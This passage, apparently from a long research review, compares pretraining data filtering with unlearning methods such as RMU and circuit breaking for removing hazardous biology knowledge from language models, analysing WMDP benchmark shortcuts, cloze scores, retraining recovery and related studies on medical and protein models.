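The researchers made two cleaner tests. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The second, a cloze test, never shows the options together. The model reads the question $q$, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each possible answer $a$ as a continuation:

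$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length $|a|$ corrects for longer answers being less probable. Questions with options such as "all of the above" don't work in this format, and removing them left 1,076 questions.

The full set of WMDP biology questions seems to overstate how much hazardous knowledge the strongly filtered model has, because some questions can be answered with shortcuts. On the full set, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the filtered model 39.9%. Filtering reduced the above-chance score by only 46%, as if the model had still learned about half of the hazardous knowledge. The filtered model scored 49.1% on the 405 questions with shortcuts, but only 24.4% on the cloze test, which is chance.

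This casts doubt on some of the older unlearning results. In the 2024 experiment, RMU lowered three models to between 31% and 34% on the full set, while a model that had hardly seen the material scored about 40%. The RMU models had been better at these questions before unlearning, so they should have been at least as good at spotting a likely answer. Their low scores looked like nearly complete forgetting at the time, but they suggest that RMU also disrupted how the models read the questions, whatever its effect on their knowledge.

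O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models had instead scored low because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving them with too little practice at such questions. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources. Both models gained about two points on the first cleaned test, so the gap between them stayed the same.

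### Circuit breaking and the two filters compared

For comparison, the researchers took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, the method that RippleBench lists as representation rerouting. It adds small trainable matrices at several layers. On retain texts, training keeps the activations as they were. On forget texts, it pushes the new activations $a_{\text{new}}$ until they have nothing in common with the original ones $a_{\text{old}}$, by driving this quantity toward zero:

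$$\cos(a_{\text{new}}, a_{\text{old}}) = \frac{a_{\text{new}}\cdot a_{\text{old}}}{\lVert a_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

Circuit breaking can move the model's activations to any direction at right angles to the original, whereas RMU moves them toward a fixed target. A second version of circuit breaking adds latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the activations to bring back the unwanted answers and trains the model to withstand the disturbance.

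The scores in the table come from the model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, published by EleutherAI, which led the project. The first three rows give above-chance losses in parentheses.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter | Circuit breaking | Circuit breaking + LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, cleaned multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 (50%) | 35.4 (42%) | 29.5 (75%) | 27.4 (87%) |
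| Hazardous biology, cloze | 36.3 | 26.8 (84%) | 24.4 (all) | 29.1 (64%) | 24.4 (all) |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 (1%) | 43.2 (9%) | 43.6 (7%) | 42.7 (11%) |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 51.9 |

Circuit breaking lowered scores more than filtering did on multiple choice, where a model can use leftover cues. On the cloze test, the filters lowered scores as much or more, but the unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance there, which left little room for scores to fall.

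A much lighter filter removed under 1% of the web documents and 2% of the final mixture, but it still lowered the above-chance cloze score by 61%. So most of what this test measures seems to come from a small share of the documents.

Small differences in the general scores are poor evidence that filtering had an effect, because the table compares single training runs. The weak filter seems to improve LAMBADA by seven points, but training on less virology is unlikely to make a model better at finishing passages. The last stage of training alone changed the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score by 16 points.

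### Did neighboring biology fall?

O'Brien and colleagues report MMLU results for the 53 subjects outside biology separately from those for high-school and college biology. They show both in a bar chart without printing the scores. They describe the effects on general ability as minor and report no apparent net loss outside biology.

With the weak filter, the average MMLU score fell by 0.1 points. If the 57 subjects counted equally, a ten-point fall in each of the four biology-related subjects would have lowered the average by 0.7 points. By this rough estimate, a large loss in biology is unlikely unless gains in other subjects offset it.

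With the strong filter, the average fell by 1.7 points. If the four biology subjects accounted for the whole drop, each would have fallen by about 24 points, probably to near chance. A small loss spread over many subjects is more plausible. A fourth filtered model, which also had the keyword-only filter in its final stage, lost 1.8 points, so the cause may be the harmless scientific text that this filter removes.

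The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because these subjects overlap with WMDP. As a result, introductory virology, the subject that RMU damaged most in 2024, has no separate score here. The models are public, so other researchers could run the missing tests with little effort.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides better evidence on closely related subjects. Rathi and Radford tried to prevent models with up to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. Their classifier labels individual tokens, so the filter can remove the words "insert the catheter" and leave the rest of the page.

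The largest models with this filter scored around chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change. In smaller models, removing whole documents harmed biology more than removing tokens did, for the same loss of medicine. At least some of that damage must therefore have come from discarding harmless text along with the medical text. The small loss that remained with token removal could have come from removing biology tokens that the classifier mistook for medicine, or from removing medical text that helps a model learn biology.

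### Giving the models the answer

O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether the models could use the missing facts when given them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the WMDP forget set. They were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered each question once without the abstract and once with it.

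According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the study, the filtered models performed almost at chance without the abstract and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. Adding either version of circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail even when the answer was in the prompt.

All the filtered models lacked the facts, with or without circuit breaking, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. They could still read about hazardous biology after filtering, but circuit breaking stopped them from processing the subject. This resembles the collapse that R²MU caused on questions about removed authors.

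The test is easy because a model can often find the answer by matching words in the abstract, so the result shows reading comprehension and not the ability to reason through a new problem in virology. The filtered models also scored slightly below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI suggests that a model does best when it can combine the passage with what it already knows. The curvature edit also left most open-book answering intact, but that test used general trivia.

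Circuit breaking did not destroy the ability to read these passages either. When the researchers trained the models further on biology papers and then supplied the abstracts, all of the safeguards failed.

An open-book test of introductory virology could show whether RMU models fail that subject because they can't recall the facts or because RMU disrupts how they process any text that looks like virology.

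### How fast the knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text from the papers behind the WMDP questions. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training.

The filtered and circuit-broken models differed even more clearly after further training on harmless Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' hazardous-biology scores stayed the same, while the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off. Doshi and Stickland had seen the same kind of recovery, but they had no control model that had never learned the material. Here the filtered models are that control. Training on Wikipedia did not teach them the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.

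In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) also trained the weakly filtered model on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier rated most hazardous. The model learned less per token from these documents than from the WMDP papers. This makes sense because the test questions came from those papers, but it also shows that the filter and the benchmark use slightly different criteria for hazardous text.

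Other experiments make filtering look much less durable. DETER is a method that trains a model against medical text during pretraining, in addition to filtering. *DETER* (2026) reports that in the largest model tested, which had about a billion parameters, 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to undo filtering alone, while undoing DETER took 2.1 million. Even 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

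The two studies probably disagree because they measure different things. *DETER* measures how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues ask the model for specific facts. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, and 100,000 tokens of text can contain only a small fraction of medical knowledge. If so, a quick recovery in loss is poor evidence that an unlearned model had kept the knowledge, since a filtered model also recovers quickly.

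Retraining an unlearned model and a filtered one side by side is more informative. Rathi and Radford did this with RMU. Their largest RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so it seemed to have the least medical knowledge. But its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining began. To match an ordinary model, it needed 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with medical tokens removed, but only 1.5 times fewer than the model trained with whole medical documents removed. The difference between suppressing knowledge and never learning it was therefore clear with token filtering, the best filter, but small with the cruder document filtering, which presumably let more medical text through.

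### Models that recognize what they never learned

Models with almost no medical knowledge can still distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on each model's activations to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. The probes worked nearly as well on the filtered models as on ordinary ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The probes did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

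Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. This would explain why they can separate medicine from everything else but not one branch of medicine from another. It would also mean that a model can recognize a subject without knowing it, so an unlearned model that still represents virology differently from history has not necessarily kept any knowledge of virology.

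### Does the separation hold in larger models?

The follow-up studies in 2026 used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did, but they included several sizes, which showed how the effect changed with model size. Filtering had a much smaller effect in Rathi and Radford's smallest models, with 61 million parameters, than in their largest. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute, and the document-filtered model with about one-thirtieth.

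The same trend appears in protein language models, which learn to predict the amino acids in a protein much as other models predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, and this effect was greater in larger models. The loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008, which is too little to matter.

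This is a clean one-way dissociation, but its label is too broad. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the damage to viral predictions, counting only virus families with enough test sequences. They were also the only family with clear damage on a test of how mutations change a protein's function. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so performance on that family had the most room to fall. The label "living things" was similarly too broad for J.B.R.'s impairment.

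As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the ones trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as the ordinary models on the mutation test for viruses, though with wide error margins. Some of what a model learns from other proteins evidently applies to viral ones too, and no filter aimed at viruses would remove it.

Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the removed virus families and restored nearly all of the lost performance. This took modest resources, though larger models needed more. The models were learning these proteins for the first time.

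### What developers report

Companies with much larger models have said little about filtering their training data. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weights model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had published how much it removed or what difference this made. A filtered model is useful as a comparison only if there is an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

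Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this text lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the score above chance. Performance did not drop significantly in chemistry and biology, MMLU as a whole, programming or prose. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology.

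That last result is useful because it shows that a filter that removes too much does damage in the same place as unlearning. The main result is weaker evidence because both models scored well below the 46% that picking the longest answer earns on the biology questions. They were poor at this test whether or not they had trained on the hazardous text, so a drop of three points may reflect test-taking as much as knowledge.

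### Never learning a subject and losing it

If a model trained on data filtered to exclude the hazardous material does well at college biology, this shows that a model can learn college biology without that material. The two may still be connected in a model that learned both. Its ability in college biology may have come to depend on what it learned from the hazardous material, in which case unlearning that material could damage the ability too.

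The models in *Deep Ignorance* are also weak. The unfiltered one scored 53% on WMDP biology, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size from 2024. The *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained to follow instructions and often repeat themselves. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it still has, as the protein models did to some extent.

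Small amounts of material on a subject can also get past any filter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French although its developers trained it on English pages, because some of those pages quoted a few French sentences. The filtered models' score of about 34% on the cleaned multiple-choice test may also partly reflect a little real knowledge, as well as any shortcuts the cleaning missed.

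The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still settle a question the unlearning experiments left open, which is whether ignorance of hazardous material is enough to explain a loss of introductory virology. Researchers could run RMU on the unfiltered model until its cloze score matched the filtered model's, then compare the two on each subject, including virology. If only the RMU model had lost introductory virology, ignorance of the hazardous material would not be enough to explain the loss. If both did equally badly, the result would be harder to interpret, because the keyword filter discards so much ordinary virology. The model trained with the lighter filter, which removed under 1% of the web documents, would be better for this comparison.
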